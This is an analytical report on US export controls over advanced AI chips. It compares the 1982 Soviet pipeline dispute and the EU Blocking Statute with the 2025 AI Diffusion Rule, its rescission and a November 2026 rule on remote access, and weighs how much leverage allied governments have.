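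When claims of jurisdiction conflict, some American courts weigh each state's interests, the company's nationality and the place where the conduct happens. The Community argued that the American government should have done the same before it imposed the 1982 controls, since most of the companies were European and would be acting in Europe. It also objected that the controls interfered with signed contracts, which earlier American embargoes on Iran and on grain for the Soviet Union had allowed companies to honour. The November 2026 rule is open to the same complaint, because it gives providers only 90 days to get licences for existing rentals.

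Some European firms had promised in their licensing contracts to follow American export rules. The European Community argued that private contracts cannot extend a state's jurisdiction. On this view, the signed statements that server builders collect from data centres would not give BIS authority over the data centres.

### The EU Blocking Statute and Iran

In 1996 the EU wrote this objection into law, after Congress passed laws penalising foreign companies for certain dealings with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The Blocking Statute, Regulation 2271/96, lists particular foreign laws in an annex and forbids EU companies to comply with them, whether actively or by deliberate omission. It also bars courts in the EU from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue to recover losses the laws cause. A company may comply only with the European Commission's permission, which the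 Commission can give when not complying would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's.

President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. The EU responded by extending the Blocking Statute to these sanctions, as Kneppelhout's *Risk of violating US sanctions as a ground for force majeure* (2021) describes. The Dutch company Pipe Survey International, which had agreed in 2017 to inspect pipelines in Iran, suspended the work when the sanctions returned. In the dispute that followed, a Rotterdam court ruled in April 2020 that the risk of sanctions alone was not *force majeure*, an event beyond a company's control that excuses it from a contract, according to Tehran Bureau's *Dutch court finds “force majeure” argument inadmissible*.

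Most large European companies left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total gave up a large Iranian gas project. It explained in May 2018 that American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing, that Americans held more than 30 per cent of its shares, and that it had over $10 billion invested in the United States. By comparison, a German company that broke the Blocking Statute risked a fine of up to €500,000.

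The statute is also hard to enforce because a company can say it stopped trading with Iran for commercial reasons, which the statute allows. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice made that explanation easier to challenge, in a case that Iran's Bank Melli brought against a German subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom. If the evidence suggests that a company ended a contract to comply with American sanctions, the company must now prove that it had another reason. But the court also told judges to consider whether keeping the contract would harm the company disproportionately, and Deutsche Telekom earned about half its revenue in the United States.

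The Blocking Statute does not stop a provider in Frankfurt from cutting off a Chinese customer to comply with BIS rules, because the statute's annex does not list the American chip controls. If the EU added them, the provider would have to choose between a European fine and losing its supply of Nvidia chips. Total left Iran in 2018 rather than risk American sanctions, which suggests that most providers would drop the customer to keep the chips.

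### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have done

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) a week before President Biden left office. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination and on where the buyer's ultimate parent company had its headquarters.

| Group | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
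|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten EU members | No licence if the buyer certified that it would meet BIS's conditions |
| Middle | Most of the world, including 17 EU members, India, Singapore and Malaysia | Licences up to a national limit, and more for approved data centre operators |
| Bottom | Macau and the D:5 countries, including China | BIS presumed that it should refuse |

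Each country in the middle group could receive chips totalling up to 790 million units of TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100s. A government that gave Washington suitable security assurances could get up to twice as much. Alibaba's largest known agreement with Megaspeed, at about 1.6 billion units, would have used up even the doubled limit. Each buyer could also get up to 26.9 million units a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

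Data centre operators that wanted more could apply to become "validated end users". BIS and other departments would examine their security measures and ties to the governments and armed forces of countries in the bottom group. An approved company from the top group could build data centres around the world, but could put no more than a quarter of its AI computing power outside that group and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. Approved American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

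Companies from the middle group could seek approval one country at a time. An approved company's limit in each country started at 633 million units and rose to about 5 billion in 2027, equivalent to some 320,000 H100s. BIS chose these limits to keep the company's clusters there about 12 months behind the largest clusters that developers would need for the most advanced models.

The rule also required the owner of the chips to apply, and if another company operated them, both needed approval. In the Johor example, the Singapore investor and the cloud provider would each have had to satisfy BIS. Under the November 2026 rule, they have to work out between themselves who should apply.

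The Diffusion Rule also restricted remote access. To receive chips without a licence, a buyer in the top group had to certify that, without BIS's permission, it would not rent customers from outside the group enough computing to train a model with 10^26 or more calculations. The 5,000 chips in Osaka could perform that many in about 103 days at their theoretical top speed, so Datasection could hardly have signed such a certificate while renting them to Tencent for three years. But BIS might not have seen the certificate, because it asked sellers to submit one only for buyers whose orders totalled at least 253 million units, and the Osaka chips come to about 180 million.

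This limit was much looser for small Chinese customers than the November 2026 rule. A developer from Hangzhou that rented 1,000 H100s in Osaka would have needed more than three years to reach 10^26 calculations, while the newer rule requires a licence for rentals of about 758 H100s or more. The older limit was also much broader, applying equally to customers from Poland, India and every other country outside the top group.

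The Diffusion Rule even gave BIS indirect control over rentals inside the United States. It required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models that were trained with at least 10^26 calculations and were more capable than the best published model. BIS told cloud providers that helping to train such a model for a customer with a parent company outside the top group of countries was a warning sign, even if the customer was an American subsidiary. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer would export the model. Chinese developers that publish their models could have avoided this control, but it covered a provider in Virginia that the present chip rules do not reach.

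### Objections from Europe and from industry

The European Commission's members for technology and trade responded the same day with the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, which called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They had already raised their concerns with Biden's officials, and they said they looked forward to working with the next administration, which was to take office a week later.

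Members of the European Parliament objected that the rule would split the EU's single market. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the 17 EU countries in the lower group, which included Poland, Portugal, Greece, Austria and the three Baltic states. EU law would let a German company move 5,000 H100s freely from Frankfurt to a new data centre in Warsaw, but the company would normally need an American licence, and the chips would use up a tenth of Poland's limit. Nor could a Polish developer rent chips in Frankfurt to train one of the largest models, because the German provider would have promised not to allow it.

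Poland's government protested publicly. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a digital industry trade association, complained that the United States was treating NATO allies unequally. Fourteen of the 17 countries belong to NATO, while Ireland, which was in the top group, does not. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reports fears that the controls could derail plans to train AI models on European supercomputers. A month earlier, the EU had chosen seven sites for shared "AI factories", including sites in Greece and Luxembourg, which were both in the lower group.

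BIS said it chose the countries in the top group for their measures against diversion and because they had companies that would use AI to advance common security interests. EU members license exports and prosecute offenders separately, so the risk of diversion could differ between them. But BIS did not publish a comparison explaining why it included Spain and excluded Portugal. The free movement of goods within the EU also weakens the case for separate limits, since a smuggler could buy chips in Madrid and drive them to Lisbon.

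Nvidia called the rule a "sweeping overreach", according to eeNews Europe's *Europe joins protests against Biden's AI chip sales restrictions*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, also protested. But companies did not all object to the same parts of the rule. In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, urged the new administration to drop the limits on quantity but keep the security standards for data centres. That position suited Microsoft, which could meet demanding standards more easily than a small competitor.

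### Why the rule ended

Two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS was repeating complaints from industry and allies, but its announcement does not show how much either group influenced the decision.

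The change of president largely explains why the US government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. Biden's officials had issued it despite industry lobbying and concerns raised by the European Commission. After 20 January 2025, the same objections went to an administration that had promised to undo Biden's AI policies and had no stake in defending the rule.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day but left the Diffusion Rule in place for almost four months, so its end was not automatic. During that time, American companies pressed for changes, and wealthy buyers in the Gulf wanted more chips than the rule allowed. BIS announced the rule's end on the day Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia, and agreements to supply Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates followed within days. Both countries had been in the rule's middle group, which was subject to those limits. Industry pressure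 and the Gulf sales therefore probably explain the timing better than Europe's protests do.

European objections seem to have mattered least. Trump was raising tariffs on European goods that spring despite much louder protests from the same governments. At most, the allies gave the administration a diplomatic reason for a decision it already had commercial and political reasons to make.

The United States formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule only in November 2026, as part of the new rule on remote access. BIS wrote then that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The new rule removed the national limits, including those on the 17 EU members, and, according to Morrison Foerster, the control on model weights. The United States still claims the authority to regulate chips made abroad. It also still ranks countries by risk, and Malaysia and four other countries now need licences as a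 result.

### What gives allies leverage over chips

In 1982 European companies had the factories, the designs and some finished compressors. Washington could punish them for delivering, but it could not stop a ship from leaving Le Havre. The countries that objected in 2025 wanted chips they did not yet have and could not make. Their only leverage was as customers. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the EU said it planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. In return, the United States promised to try to make such exports easier.

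A data centre that already has its chips is in a position closer to Dresser France's. If Malaysia ordered a provider in Johor to honour its contract with a Chinese customer, BIS could not switch the chips off. But a compressor can serve a pipeline for decades, while a cloud provider needs new chips every few years to keep its customers, so losing future supplies would hurt the provider more. The European governments also wanted the pipeline finished, as the companies did, whereas the Malaysian government has told its data centres to comply. No host government has ordered a provider to defy the new rule.

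The allies with the most leverage are those that control things the United States badly needs, such as Taiwan's chip factories and Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment. The Dutch and Japanese governments could threaten to relax their own controls on equipment for China, which would damage American policy far more than a legal protest. But Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan were all in the top group in 2025, and none is among the five countries that BIS singled out in 2026, so they have had the least reason to resist. That could change if BIS's rule costs Japanese providers large contracts like the one in Osaka.

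Acting together also helped the allies in 1982. The European Community protested on behalf of ten countries, and Britain resisted even though its prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was one of Reagan's closest allies. The United States wanted those governments' help with its wider policy towards the Soviet Union, and a long quarrel would have put that help at risk. The five countries in the 2026 rule have no common trade authority, and some of them compete for the same data centres. If Malaysia held out alone, investors could move to a neighbour that cooperated.

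American companies may be foreign governments' best supporters in such a dispute. Nvidia still wants to sell chips abroad, and companies can still comment on the rule. But BIS has exempted American cloud companies from the licence requirement for the five countries, so they have little reason to oppose it on behalf of their Malaysian competitors. They have more reason to oppose the limit on renting to Chinese customers, which applies to them too.

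The change of president did the most to end the Diffusion Rule, and the next one is not due until January 2029. Congress is unlikely to demand looser controls before then, since the House has already voted by a large majority to give BIS more power over remote access.
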